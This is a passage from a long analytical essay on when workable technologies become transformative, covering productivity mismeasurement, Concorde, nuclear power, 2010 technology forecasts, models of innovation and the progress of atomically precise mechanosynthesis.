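Here *zI/Y* is measured investment in the new technology as a share of output. The ratio *λ/z* is the total value of assets that firms create for each dollar of that investment, including those that accountants miss. The growth rates of investment and the capital stock are *g*<sub>I</sub> and *g*<sub>K</sub>.

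Suppose each dollar of measured investment comes with two dollars of hidden investment, so that *λ/z* is 3, and measured investment is 1% of output. If measured investment is growing by 30% a year and the capital stock by 10%, official figures understate productivity growth by 2 × 0.01 × 0.20, or 0.4 percentage points. Later, measured investment might be 3% of output and growing by only 5% a year while the stock still grows by 10%. Official figures then overstate productivity growth by 0.3 points. Once investment and the stock grow at the same rate, the error disappears, even if firms are still spending a great deal on hidden assets.

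Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the hidden assets from share prices. If investors value a company at much more than its recorded assets, the difference may represent procedures and skills that its accounts leave out. An earlier study they cite found up to $12 of market value for each dollar of computer equipment, with a wide margin of error. However, a high share price can also reflect monopoly power or over-optimism. The model rules out monopoly power by assuming that firms are competitive, which is a strong assumption for large software companies.

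In the revised version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the true level of American productivity was 11.3% above the official one at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. By these estimates, official figures missed about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year between those dates. American productivity growth slowed by more than a full point after 2004, so hidden investment can account for less than a third of the slowdown. The 11.3% gap implies that official figures were already missing some growth before 2004, which makes hidden investment's share of the slowdown even smaller. The J-curve convincingly explains how the statistics can go wrong, but it does not explain most of this slowdown.

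### Delayed or just less important?

When a technology disappoints for a decade, people who believe in it can always say it needs more time. The rival explanation is that some technologies matter less than their promoters say, and Gordon has applied it to recent digital technology as a whole. One version of this explanation rests purely on arithmetic. The economist Daniel Sichel, whose estimates David cites, calculated that computer hardware and software added only about 0.26 percentage points a year to American growth between 1987 and 1993, because they were still a small part of the economy's capital.

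Slow national productivity growth could mean that a technology's benefits are delayed or that the technology is overrated, and it can also have unrelated causes. Luohan Academy's *Rise of Intangibles and Stagnation in Productivity Growth* mentions slow labour force growth and low interest rates. Evidence from inside firms is more useful. If the benefits are delayed, firms that have already reorganised should be doing much better than similar firms that have only bought the equipment. If the technology is overrated, even the firms that use it best should gain little from it.

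Electric motors passed this test, since Crocker reported 20–30% more output almost two decades before the national figures rose. The results for computers are encouraging but less clear. Studies that David reviews found unusually high returns in firms with many computers, but most of the excess disappeared once researchers accounted for skilled staff, training and reorganisation. The delay explanation predicts this, but well-run firms may also be the ones that buy computers and train people. A stronger test would follow the same firms before and after they reorganised and compare them with firms that had not yet done so.

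The breadth of productivity gains is another clue to whether a technology is general-purpose. In the 1920s, productivity rose in nearly every branch of manufacturing, whereas David and Wright note that growth in the 1970s and 1980s was concentrated in scattered industries. If only the industry that makes a technology becomes more productive, there is little evidence that the technology is general-purpose, however fast it improves.

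The delay explanation can also be tested if its supporters track the hidden spending directly, for example by counting the hours that staff spend on training and redesign. As that spending levels off, measured productivity should start to rise faster than true productivity. If ten years pass with no such rise, the spending probably did not create the assets that supporters supposed. By this standard, computers raised productivity between 1995 and 2005, but anyone who says a larger gain is still to come needs to show which firms are already getting it.

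## Does a workable technology always become transformative?

For the duration studies, researchers chose only technologies that had eventually spread. But Kline and Rosenberg note in *An Overview of Innovation* that the great majority of inventions recorded at the US Patent Office never went on sale. This is weak evidence about workable technologies, because many patents cover things that barely work. Supersonic airliners and nuclear power stations are better evidence, because both worked for decades.

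### Supersonic passenger flight

In 1962, Britain and France agreed to build Concorde, an airliner that could cruise at twice the speed of sound. The prototype flew in 1969, and Concordes carried passengers from 1976 to 2003. A British committee predicted in 1959 that the market might support 150 to 500 supersonic airliners, but only 14 Concordes entered service, all with the two countries' state airlines. The Soviet Union's Tu-144 flew before Concorde but carried passengers only briefly. Congress stopped funding an American rival in 1971, after the government had spent more than $800 million without completing an aircraft.

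Concorde had five of Hall's six properties of technical takeoff, including focused effort and money. According to *When Missions Fail* (Kelsey, 2023), more than 24,000 people were working on it in Britain alone in the early 1970s. Hansard (1974), the record of the British parliament, gives a joint development cost of £1,070 million. The first estimate was £150–170 million, though inflation accounts for part of the difference.

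Concorde lacked only one of the properties, the "crack in the dam", because no better supersonic airliner followed it. The money spent on it was a misleading sign, because it came from governments that wanted prestige and an aircraft industry, and their treaty had no exit clause.

The simplest explanation for the failure is cost. An airliner needs a thin, swept-back shape to cruise faster than sound, but that shape gives poor lift at take-off and landing. Concorde's designers found a wing that worked at both high and low speeds, but passengers and cargo still made up only about 6% of the aircraft's weight, compared with 20% for a Boeing 747. Extra structure equal to 1% of the total weight would therefore displace a sixth of Concorde's payload, but only a twentieth of a 747's.

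Concorde cost about twice as much as a 747 to buy and to run, and had about a quarter of the capacity, so each seat cost roughly eight times as much. Kline and Rosenberg put its fuel cost per passenger mile at 15 or more times a 747's. That looks high, since a more common estimate is that supersonic flight uses five to seven times as much fuel. By either estimate, the rise in oil prices after 1973 hurt Concorde far more than its competitors.

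Supporters of supersonic aviation prefer to blame regulation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains that researchers could not then identify a level of sonic boom that people on the ground would accept. The ban closed routes such as New York to Los Angeles, so the development cost had to be spread over fewer aircraft.

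But the overland ban hardly affected London to New York, which is almost entirely over water. In its early years Concorde made a profit only on that route, and that profit excluded the cost of developing and buying the aircraft. British Airways had expected to fly each Concorde 7.5 hours a day but averaged only 2.6. If the ban had been the main obstacle, the airline would have kept its aircraft busy over the ocean.

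Demand was also weak, though this is hard to separate from cost. Kline and Rosenberg observe that few people would pay several hundred dollars extra to save a few hours. Boom Supersonic's *Why hasn’t airline travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* puts Concorde's eventual fare at $20,000 in 2016 dollars and says it was hard to find 100 people who could routinely pay that. Boom is developing a new supersonic airliner, so it has an interest in blaming Concorde's 1960s technology instead of supersonic travel itself. Still, it concedes elsewhere that Concorde "died because it was too expensive to operate".

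Smithsonian magazine's *Why We Don’t Have an SST* disputes that supersonic flight must be uneconomical, and blames politics and entrenched business interests for misdirecting later attempts. A rule change could test part of this argument. In mid-2026 the FAA proposed replacing the ban on supersonic flight over land with a limit of 0.11 pounds per square foot on the pressure a boom exerts at the ground. Concorde's boom exerted about 2 pounds per square foot, so it would still have had to slow down over land. The rule was still a proposal in August, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*. If airlines buy large numbers of aircraft that meet the limit, the ban will seem a more important obstacle than it does now.

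Concorde also shows a weakness in defining technical takeoff by a run of improvements, because poor sales can prevent them. Its makers planned a version with more range and quieter engines, but never built it because the first version had not sold. If every commercial failure were said not to have reached technical takeoff for this reason, economic takeoff would follow technical takeoff by definition. A better test is whether engineers had a working version that they knew how to improve, whether or not anyone paid them to do it. Concorde passes that test, but economic takeoff did not follow.

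### Nuclear power's long stall

Nuclear power got much further, and it counts as a success in the samples of Gross and colleagues and of Bento and Wilson. World capacity more than doubled in the 1980s, from about 135 gigawatts to about 320, but then took three decades to grow by another quarter. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity peaked at about 17.5% in 1996 and had fallen to about 9% by 2024. Reactors generated barely more electricity that year than in 2006.

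Nuclear power stalled in some countries but not in others. France built most of its reactors in the 15 years after 1974 and still gets about two-thirds of its electricity from them. China connected its first power reactor in 1991 and had more than 55 by 2025. In the United States, utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and the next round of orders in 2008. Germany closed its last three reactors in 2023.

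American orders for nuclear reactors collapsed about five years before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, to which many people date the stall. Slower growth in demand for electricity explains the collapse better. American electricity use had been growing by about 7% a year, and utilities had ordered reactors on the assumption that this would continue. After the oil crisis of 1973, growth fell to less than half that rate, and many of the planned power stations had no customers.

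The accident mattered more for the reactors already under construction. Regulators demanded changes to half-built plants, and contractors had to redo finished work. It is difficult to say how much of the extra cost was due to regulation, because poor management and low productivity on site also caused delays. Delay is expensive in itself. Suppose a utility spends $5 billion on a reactor, in equal yearly instalments, with borrowed money at 8% interest:

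- If construction takes five years, the utility owes about $5.9 billion when the reactor opens.
- If it takes 22 years, the utility owes about $12.6 billion, without having bought any more concrete or steel.

*Britain counts the cost of wasted energy* (Kay, 2002) recounts the history of Dungeness B, the first of Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactor (AGR) stations. Construction began in 1965, but the station did not enter service until 22 years later, in 1987, and it needed several more years to reach its intended output. Between 1967 and 1969, before any full-size AGR had run, Britain ordered four more AGR stations, to two modified designs. Those stations were also very late and cost several times their budgets.

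This is close to the reverse of technical takeoff, in which builders test each change before making the next. France did better by having one state utility order long series of similar reactors, and South Korea later did much the same. Their records suggest that nuclear power need not be unaffordable, and that safety rules alone are not to blame where it is, since both countries had regulators. The recent American reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, also suggest that safety rules are not the only problem. Regulators had licensed the design before the main construction began, but the suppliers had not finished the detailed engineering. The two reactors opened about seven years late, in 2023 and 2024, and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate.

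The economist David Henderson calculated in 1977 that the AGRs and Concorde had together lost Britain £4.4 billion, or about £33 billion in 2023 prices. He blamed officials with a stake in the projects for dominating the advice ministers received, and Kelsey's archival research supports this. But Soft Machines' *Revisiting the UK’s nuclear AGR programme* judges the reactors less harshly. It accepts that Britain managed their construction very badly, but points out that they have run well past their design lives and predicts that people will miss them. Both views are reasonable, because once a country has paid for a reactor, running it can be sensible even if building it was a mistake.

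Even without the stall, nuclear power might not have transformed much. Electric motors let factory owners rearrange their buildings in ways that steam engines didn't allow. Nuclear electricity is identical to electricity from coal, so customers could do nothing new with it unless it was much cheaper, and in most countries it wasn't.

Adoption of a workable technology can also depend on its competitors becoming worse. Kline and Rosenberg's example is synthetic rubber. Chemists had done most of the basic research before the First World War, but natural rubber was cheap, so the synthetic version "deserved to be neglected". The Second World War cut off supplies of natural rubber, and governments paid for development. Synthetic rubber had been uneconomic in 1935, but by the end of the war it was cheap enough to keep many of its customers.

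### Five predictions from 2010

Technical takeoffs are harder to identify while they are happening than in hindsight, as with Concorde and nuclear power. In 2010 Brian Wang, who writes the technology site Next Big Future, tried to identify them as they happened by applying the phases of Hall's model to quantum dots, RNA-interference drugs, stem cells, high-temperature superconductors and a fusion design called inertial electrostatic confinement. Wang expected several of them to have substantial economic effects before 2020, and forecast that the fusion design would reach a clear technical takeoff in about two years and economic takeoff five to seven years after that.

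The table applies the 2020 deadline to all five, which may be slightly harsh on any for which Wang had a later date in mind.

| Technology | By 2020 | By 2026 | Technical takeoff correctly identified? | Economic timing correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | In several million new televisions a year | An established display technology | Yes | Partly: a sales takeoff |
| RNA-interference drugs | First approval in 2018; sales of about $0.4 billion in 2020 | At least eight approved drugs; sales above $2 billion in 2024 | Yes | No |
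| Stem cells | A handful of new approved treatments | First US approval of a mesenchymal cell therapy, in 2024 | Too broad to score | No |
| High-temperature superconductors | Tape on sale; power cables of about a kilometre | New demand from fusion magnets | Yes | No |
| Electrostatic fusion | No net power | No net power | No | No |

**Quantum dots** are semiconductor crystals a few nanometres across, whose size determines the colour of light they absorb or emit. A much-publicised use in 2010 was a camera sensor from a young company, InVisage. University of Toronto Engineering, whose researchers had developed the underlying science, said the sensor could be in devices "early next year". No major phone maker had adopted it by 2017, when Apple bought the company. SiliconANGLE's *Apple quietly acquired quantum dot startup InVisage* (2017) reports that InVisage had raised about $98 million. Some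 of its employees joined Apple while others were looking for work, according to eeNews Analog's *Apple acquires image sensor pioneer InVisage*.

Quantum dots spread through televisions instead. Sony sold the first quantum-dot sets in 2013, and Samsung later sold millions a year. That passes the sales-takeoff test, but it is a small part of the more than 200 million televisions sold worldwide each year, and better colours don't change how an economy works.

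Cells use **RNA interference** to switch off a gene by destroying the messages copied from it. A drug can trigger this process with a short piece of RNA, if the RNA reaches the right cells intact. Calando Pharmaceuticals, founded in 2005 according to *Cyclodextrin-Containing Polymers*, packed the RNA in polymer particles designed to enter tumours. In 2008 its drug became the first to use RNA carried by nanoparticles in a trial for solid tumours.

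The drug did what its designers intended. The review *Rewriting Tumor Entry Rules* reports that researchers found the target gene's message cut at the predicted place in patients' tumours, the first such evidence in people for a drug given through the bloodstream. But some patients had serious side effects, including two of the five in one part of the trial. The trial ended in 2012, according to *Clinical Advances of siRNA-Based Nanotherapeutics for Cancer Treatment*, and regulators have still not approved a cancer drug that uses Calando's type of particle.

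The wider technology recovered. American regulators approved the first RNA-interference drug, Alnylam's patisiran, in August 2018, for a rare nerve disease. Alnylam sold about $360 million of RNA-interference drugs in 2020, roughly 0.03% of what the world spent on medicines. Most of the later drugs act in the liver, which is much easier to reach than a tumour. One of them, approved in 2025, came from Arrowhead, once Calando's parent company.

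Investment was a poor guide to technical takeoff. Merck paid $1.1 billion for an RNA-interference company in 2006 and sold it to Alnylam for $175 million in 2014. Roche announced in November 2010 that it was leaving the field. Someone judging by funding would have concluded that the technology had taken off in 2006 and changed their mind in 2011, seven years before the first approval.

**Stem cells** are too varied for a single verdict. In 2010, the claim that "stem cells are taking off" was out of date for blood-forming stem cells, which doctors had been transplanting from bone marrow for decades. It was premature for embryonic stem cells. The American company Geron treated the first patient in a trial of a treatment based on them in October 2010, then abandoned the programme a year later to save money. The claim was roughly right for mesenchymal cells, although progress was slow. Canada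 approved one treatment in 2012, but the United States did not approve its successor until December 2024.

**High-temperature superconductors** carry electricity without resistance when cooled with liquid nitrogen, which is far cheaper than the liquid helium that older superconductors need. Physicists discovered the first ones in 1986. By 2010 manufacturers were selling superconducting tape and steadily improving it. That satisfies the test for technical takeoff, although Wang did not spot it early. By 2020 utilities had tried the tape in a few power cables, including one about a kilometre long in the German city of Essen, but ordinary copper was good enough almost everywhere else. In 2021 a team from MIT and the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems used the tape in a large magnet with a field of 20 teslas. Fusion companies still have no product to sell, but they have since become important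 buyers of the tape, so a market may be developing.

**Electrostatic fusion** was the clearest failure. These devices use electric fields to drive atomic nuclei together, and they do produce fusion. In the 1960s, the engineer Robert Hirsch reached about ten billion reactions a second. Each reaction released 17.6 million electronvolts, so the machine produced about 0.03 watts while consuming kilowatts. In 2010, the US Navy was paying a small company, EMC2, to develop a version that used magnets to contain the electrons. EMC2 published evidence in 2015 that the magnets held electrons better under certain conditions, but it never built a machine that produced more power than it used, and the Navy's support ended.

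The economic half of that forecast would have been bold even if the physics had worked. Earlier kinds of power station typically took about four decades to go from invention to widespread use. To reach economic takeoff five to seven years after technical takeoff, as forecast, a new kind would have had to match the fastest cases on record, such as jet airliners.

Wang did much better on the technical question than on the economic one, with three correct forecasts against one that was partly correct. The technical score slightly overstates Wang's skill, because it was fairly safe to say that a broad field such as quantum dots was improving, and much harder to pick the product or company that would benefit. The sample is also tiny and comes from one enthusiast, so it doesn't establish a general error rate for such forecasts.

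The error in the fusion forecast was avoidable. Nobody had a fusion device that produced more energy than it consumed, which is the essential function of a power source, so there was nothing to improve in Hall's sense. The other technologies already had working versions, which a forecaster could have confirmed in 2010. This small body of evidence suggests that forecasters can recognise a technical takeoff soon after it starts if they insist on a working version and ignore promises about the next one. The date of the economic takeoff depended on factors the model leaves out, such as drug trials, the price of copper and the tastes of television buyers.

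### Do technologies move through stages at all?

Kline and Rosenberg make a more basic criticism of stage models. They argue that the linear model, in which research leads to development, then production, then marketing, gets the causes of innovation wrong. This way of describing innovation became common after the Second World War. In 1991, Rosenberg wrote that everyone knows the linear model "is dead", in a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2022).

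In Kline and Rosenberg's alternative, the *chain-linked model*, innovation usually starts with a design. A firm sees a possible market, sketches a product, works out the details, tests it, redesigns it, makes it and sells it. Information also flows backwards at every step. Test results lead engineers to revise the design, and customers' complaints shape the next version. Boeing's 707 beat its rivals partly because Boeing quickly corrected its first guesses about the size and range airlines wanted.

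Science contributes throughout this chain rather than starting it. Engineers with a problem first use what they know, then ask colleagues, search the literature and consult experts. They start new research only if all of that fails, because research is slow and expensive. Sometimes research leads directly to a new product, as with lasers and semiconductors. Industry also supplies scientists with instruments and problems. Ludwig Prandtl's work on the flow of air over wings, for example, gave rise to a branch of mathematics.

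Kline and Rosenberg's best counterexample to the idea that theory must come first is the bicycle. When they were writing, in the 1980s, an expert in dynamics had recently tried and failed to analyse the stability of a bicycle with a rider, even though inventors had built the bicycle a century earlier and improved it ever since.

Hall's sequence is open to the same criticism, because it puts theory second and experiment third. It fits some cases well, such as steam, whose pioneers did need to know that the atmosphere has weight. But the science of heat engines came after Watt and owed much to engineers' attempts to understand his machines. Economic takeoff, or the lack of it, can also affect technical progress. Concorde stopped improving because it didn't sell, and synthetic rubber became cheaper because a wartime government bought it in bulk.

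One reply is that critics have been attacking a position few people held. *Linear model of innovation* reproduces a passage arguing that supporters never upheld the model as strongly as the attacks on it suggest, and that a clear statement of it is hard to find. Hall's own indifference to the pathway is also inconsistent with the belief that research must follow fixed steps.

A stronger reply is that one milestone can precede another without causing it. Titley and Warwick (2015), in *Understanding the UK Low Carbon Energy Innovation System*, accept that innovation seldom goes straight from basic research to use, but they still keep a sequence of stages because it helps people track a technology's progress and find the gaps where promising technologies get stuck. Similarly, a historian can say that steam engines pumped water from mines before they pulled trains without claiming that the first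 use caused the second. Hall's two takeoffs can be useful dates even if each influenced the other.

That reply preserves the model as a description but gives up most of its power to predict. If technical takeoff doesn't cause economic takeoff, reaching the first is no reason to expect the second on any particular schedule. A forecaster has to give a separate reason, by showing who will buy the technology, what it will replace and what it will cost. Wang's forecasts and the 1959 committee's forecast of up to 500 airliners both needed that extra argument.

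## Has nanotechnology reached either takeoff?

Hall's table lists molecular machine tools for technical takeoff, and nanofactories, molecular recycling and cheap super-materials for economic takeoff. Quantum dots are nanotechnology in the everyday sense, but they don't meet either standard. In 2010, the "You are here" label on Hall's slide pointed to experimentation.

By that table, neither takeoff has happened. Nobody has a molecular machine tool that can make another, and *Engines of Creation at 40* (Ventura, 2026) still describes the nanofactory as a long-term goal. But the central step, in which a machine makes a strong chemical bond by pressing one molecule against a chosen spot, recently went from theory to repeatable experiment.

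### How molecular manufacturing would work

The physicist Richard Feynman sketched an early version in a 1959 talk, *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*. An operator would use remote-controlled hands to build quarter-size hands and lathes. Those would be used to build a set at one-sixteenth of full size, and so on. If each set made ten of the next, six rounds would give a million lathes, each about 4,000 times smaller than the original. Feynman calculated that even a billion of them would use less than 2% of the material in one ordinary lathe.

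Feynman also saw difficulties. Machinists would have to improve the tools' accuracy at every round, because the same error matters more in a smaller lathe. Very small parts would also stick together, so an unscrewed nut wouldn't drop off its bolt. Near the end of the talk, he suggested arranging individual atoms, and saw nothing in physics to forbid it as long as the result was chemically stable.

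Drexler's 1986 book proposed *assemblers*, devices that would hold reactive molecules in position so that they bond where the designer wants. According to a summary of a later edition, *Engines of creation 2.0* (2006), assemblers could build almost anything from common raw materials, including more assemblers. Drexler never claimed that they could build everything that could exist.

In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid and collide at random. Chemists control the result by choosing molecules that react in one place and not in others. In *mechanosynthesis*, a machine carries each molecule to its place, so it can cause a reaction at one site but not at an identical site beside it. The machine's push can also supply energy for the reaction.

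By 1992 Drexler had designed a factory around this idea. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of self-copying machinery, describes how it would turn a solution of small organic molecules into a 1-kilogram object about 20 centimetres across in about an hour:

1. Sorting mechanisms take molecules from the solution and turn them the right way round.
2. Mill-like mechanisms join the molecules into small parts.
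3. Mechanical arms join the small parts into larger ones, and progressively larger machines continue until the product is complete. The factory has ten stages in all.

To build a one-kilogram product from carbon in an hour, a factory would have to place about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. If its machines add atoms in pairs, they must make about 7 × 10²¹ additions a second. Drexler argued that each mechanism could perform about a million operations a second, so the factory would need about 7 × 10¹⁵ mechanisms. If each contained ten million carbon atoms, together they would weigh less than two grams. Small machines can work this fast because their parts travel shorter distances. By Drexler's reasoning, parts a million times smaller can repeat their motion a million times as often.

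Nobody could build 7 × 10¹⁵ mechanisms one at a time, so the scheme depends on autogeny, in which mechanisms make copies of themselves. Starting with one mechanism, 53 doublings would be enough. The copying need not involve free-roaming robots. Allis reports in *Productive Nanosystems* that at a 2007 conference Drexler described the original "replicator" as obsolete for practical reasons. In the newer version, a whole factory makes the parts for another.

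### Smalley's objections

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had won a Nobel Prize for the discovery of fullerenes, cage-shaped molecules of carbon. In a 2001 *Scientific American* article quoted by the Foresight Institute, Smalley wrote that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers". He thought such fingers would be too fat, because they would be made of atoms and several would not fit around one reaction. He also thought they would be too sticky, because the atom they carried would bond to them.

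Drexler answered in an open letter. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains that letter and three more between the two. Drexler said assemblers would have no such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes, the machines that make proteins in cells, already position molecules without them. The atoms in a reacting molecule stay attached to their neighbours, so nothing has to hold each one separately.

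Smalley accepted the comparison with enzymes but used it against Drexler. Enzymes work in water, he argued, and living things have never made a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. If assemblers needed water, they could make little beyond "the meat and bone of biology", and if they didn't, Drexler would have to explain a kind of chemistry that nobody knew how to do. Drexler replied that conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together in place of the liquid, and that keeping molecules apart until the right moment would prevent most unwanted reactions. In his last letter, Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together would produce a reaction, but usually the wrong one, and that the list of reliable reactions might be very short.

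The objection about fingers failed because Drexler had not proposed any. The objection about water was too broad, since manufacturers already grew diamond and semiconductors from gases. In a 2004 letter reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler said that no scientist had been willing to endorse it. The warning about wrong reactions was much better. Drexler proposed trying different positions, molecules or surroundings, or choosing another product. That was a sensible research plan, but hardly anyone had done the experiments.

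### What the 2006 review concluded

In 2003 Congress asked for a review of whether molecular self-assembly could be used for manufacturing. In self-assembly, parts drift together and lock into place without a machine to guide them. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of the resulting review, concluded that it was feasible for materials and simple devices. Complicated products are harder to make this way because simple self-assembly cannot correct errors. If one part in a thousand goes in wrongly, about 37% of products with 1,000 parts would be perfect, but only about one in 22,000 of those with 10,000 parts.

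The committee also considered Drexler's proposals and found that the technical arguments used accepted science, but that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or energy efficiency of the factories he proposed. A structure can be stable in a computer model even if nobody knows how to build it, and the tools for building these structures did not exist. The committee compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets and to current studies of space elevators. A rocket put a satellite into orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, but nobody has built a space elevator.

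The committee recommended funding research that could produce experimental demonstrations. Supporters emphasised this recommendation, as in the Foresight Institute headline *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*. But the committee also refused to say whether the factories would ever work well enough to matter.

### The 2007 roadmap

*Productive Nanosystems* (2007), a roadmap from Battelle and the Foresight Nanotech Institute, tried to break the long-term goal into tasks. Researchers drew it up through workshops at three American national laboratories, and Hall contributed material. Its target was the *atomically precise productive nanosystem*, a nanoscale machine that has every atom in a known place and makes other such structures under programmable control. Allis, a chemist who worked on the roadmap, considered the ribosome the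 closest existing example. It reads a genetic message and joins amino acids in the order given.

The roadmap recommended work on two routes. The first used a scanning probe, which moves a very fine tip across a surface. For this route, the roadmap called for tips that researchers could reproduce exactly, tips that could pick up and release molecules in a known arrangement, and positioning to within 0.1 nanometres. The second used DNA and proteins that fold or assemble themselves. Researchers would make large DNA frameworks and attach other components at chosen points.

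The paper called for products along the way, starting with ones that need little material, such as sensors and catalysts. It also predicted that chipmakers would need atomic precision within about 15 years to keep improving chips at the historical rate. But by 2022, leading chips still had features many atoms wide, and manufacturers did not control the position of each atom.

### What researchers have built

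Another of Hall's slides ranks machinery by capability and can also be used to rank the results. From least to most capable, the levels and Hall's everyday-size examples are things that only have a shape (a hammer), things with moving parts (a wagon), things with power (a car) and things that produce other things (a factory).

DNA origami reached the first of these levels in 2006. Paul Rothemund, at the California Institute of Technology, mixed a long strand of virus DNA with about 200 short strands. The short strands stuck to chosen places on the long one and pulled them together, folding it into a shape about 100 nanometres across. Allis called this a turning point for many researchers, because it let them design complicated structures and make billions of copies at once.

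DNA structures can also copy a pattern. In 2017 a group at New York University linked small DNA rafts so that each linked pair served as a template for another. Twenty-four cycles of temperature changes and ultraviolet light produced more than seven million copies. The growth was exponential, but the researchers supplied the rafts ready-made, so nearly everything in each copy was what NASA's lunar factory study called a vitamin part, meaning one supplied from outside.

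Chemists have made molecules with moving parts and even motors. Jean-Pierre Sauvage, Fraser Stoddart and Ben Feringa shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work, and Stoddart had been on the roadmap's steering committee. These machines are still hard to steer. *Gold-Silver Tracks Steer Nanovehicles Along Defined Paths* (Jain, 2026) describes simulations in which gold tracks set into silver guided car-shaped molecules. How well the tracks worked depended on temperature, track width and the stiffness of the molecule. The result is useful for design, but the study did not test real vehicles.

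In 2013, David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester reported a machine that comes closer to a factory. A molecular ring moves along a track, picks up three amino acids in order and joins them. Each bond takes hours to form, whereas a bacterial ribosome can add about 20 amino acids a second. Chemists also have to build the machine and load the amino acids onto its track beforehand.

Scanning probes started with much better control and much lower output. In 1989 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer at IBM spelled the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on nickel. The work took 22 hours at 4 kelvin (−269°C), according to the essay *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* The atoms were only weakly attached to the surface. In the 1990s a group at the University of Illinois used current from a probe to remove chosen hydrogen atoms from silicon, leaving a pattern that was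 stable at room temperature.

Researchers are now automating this kind of work. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory has an AI system that can position individual molecules. China has a broader programme in "atomic-level manufacturing". *中国原子级制造* (孙, 2026) reports that one facility led by Nanjing University can generate thousands of new artificial molecular species in five minutes. The physicist Song Fengqi, who announced this, expects industrial growth within ten years. But the programme includes chip processing and films one atom thick, which could succeed commercially without bringing a self-copying factory any closer.

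### Building with carbon, a pair of atoms at a time

The results closest to Drexler's proposal come from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. It has the reproducible tips described in the roadmap, because each tip is a single molecule.

In an ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope, a metal tip moves over a flat surface, and nobody can be sure how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged. CBN reversed the setup by putting a flat silicon chip on the probe and tall molecules on the surface below. Each molecule can act as a tip to image the chip and as a tool to change it. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2026) reports that the team used one of these molecules to pull a single hydrogen atom off the chip.

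The next step was to add atoms. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, describe the procedure:

1. Cover the silicon with hydrogen so that it doesn't react, then remove two hydrogen atoms to expose the building site.
2. Remove the iodine atom that caps a tool molecule, which exposes a reactive pair of carbon atoms.
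3. Set the voltage to zero and bring the chip and the tool together, going 50 trillionths of a metre deeper on each approach, until they react.
4. Pull them apart. The bond between the carbon and the tool breaks, and the carbon pair stays on the chip.

The team placed nine pairs of carbon atoms in the shape of an X. It also attached new pairs to ones already on the chip, making chains of four carbon atoms. One sequence of four additions had success rates of 93%, 97%, 92% and 84%, so the chance of completing all four was about 70%.

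These experiments answer much of Smalley's last objection. In a vacuum, with no enzyme and no water, a simple movement usually produced the intended reaction. But this worked only because the team had prepared the surface. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports that on bare silicon, the same tool left its carbon behind in only 54% of trials. In many of the other trials it pulled out a silicon atom instead, and the team could rarely plan more than about five steps.

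Blue and colleagues then redesigned the tool, mainly by replacing one germanium atom with carbon, the kind of adjustment Drexler had recommended. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 trials, 100 of them at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Smalley's guess about a very short list looks more accurate so far, because CBN's tools can only remove hydrogen, remove silicon and add pairs of carbon atoms.

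CBN's tools are also a long way from making their own parts. A carbon-placing tool contains about 50 atoms of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen, germanium and iodine, but the tools have placed only carbon. Each tool delivers one pair of carbon atoms, then the team moves to a fresh one. Chemists make all the tools by ordinary synthesis.

| System | What it makes | Where its working parts come from |
|---|---|---|
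| CBN's molecular tools | Patterns of up to 18 carbon atoms | Chemists make the tools in bulk |
| Self-copying DNA rafts | Copies of a linked pattern | Researchers supply finished rafts |
| Leigh's molecular machine | Chains of three amino acids | Chemists build and load it |
| Ribosomes in a living cell | Proteins, including their own | The cell makes them from nutrients |

Accuracy is another obstacle. If each step had a 93% chance of success, a sequence of 100 steps would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. A machine with a million separately placed parts would need less than one error per million steps to have even a 50% chance of being perfect. Repairing errors could relax this requirement, and Blue and colleagues have removed stray silicon atoms as a first form of error correction.

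In 2007 Allis thought it absurd to predict that scientists would still be unable to pull a carbon atom out of diamond 50 years later. Now, 19 years later, Allis and the rest of the CBN team can do something similar with silicon. Future Timeline (2026) quotes Allis as having worked on the theory for more than 22 years before these experiments, and describes the applications as a distant goal.

CBN's work still counts as experimentation in Hall's scheme. It most resembles Otto Lilienthal's gliders, in that it demonstrates one necessary function and improves with each version, but the complete technology doesn't exist yet.

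The last row of the table arguably meets Hall's requirement already, since ribosomes are molecular machine tools and biologists have been reprogramming cells since the 1970s. Hall accepts that biotechnology rests on an autogenous base, but lists it separately from nanotechnology. That separation is reasonable, because cells cannot make most of what Drexler's factory would make. The two technologies would be much harder to separate if engineers used proteins to build machines that worked outside water and with other materials.

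### Why nanotechnology became a large industry anyway

The US government defines nanotechnology broadly, as work that controls matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres and uses properties that come from the small size (National Research Council, *A Matter of Size*, 2006). This definition doesn't require a machine that builds other machines.

Chipmakers therefore became part of the nanotechnology industry without changing the work they had done for decades. The newest factories in 2006 made wires as narrow as 90 nanometres, and some features were smaller. Coatings, catalysts, quantum dots and the fatty particles that carry RNA vaccines into cells also qualify as nanotechnology.

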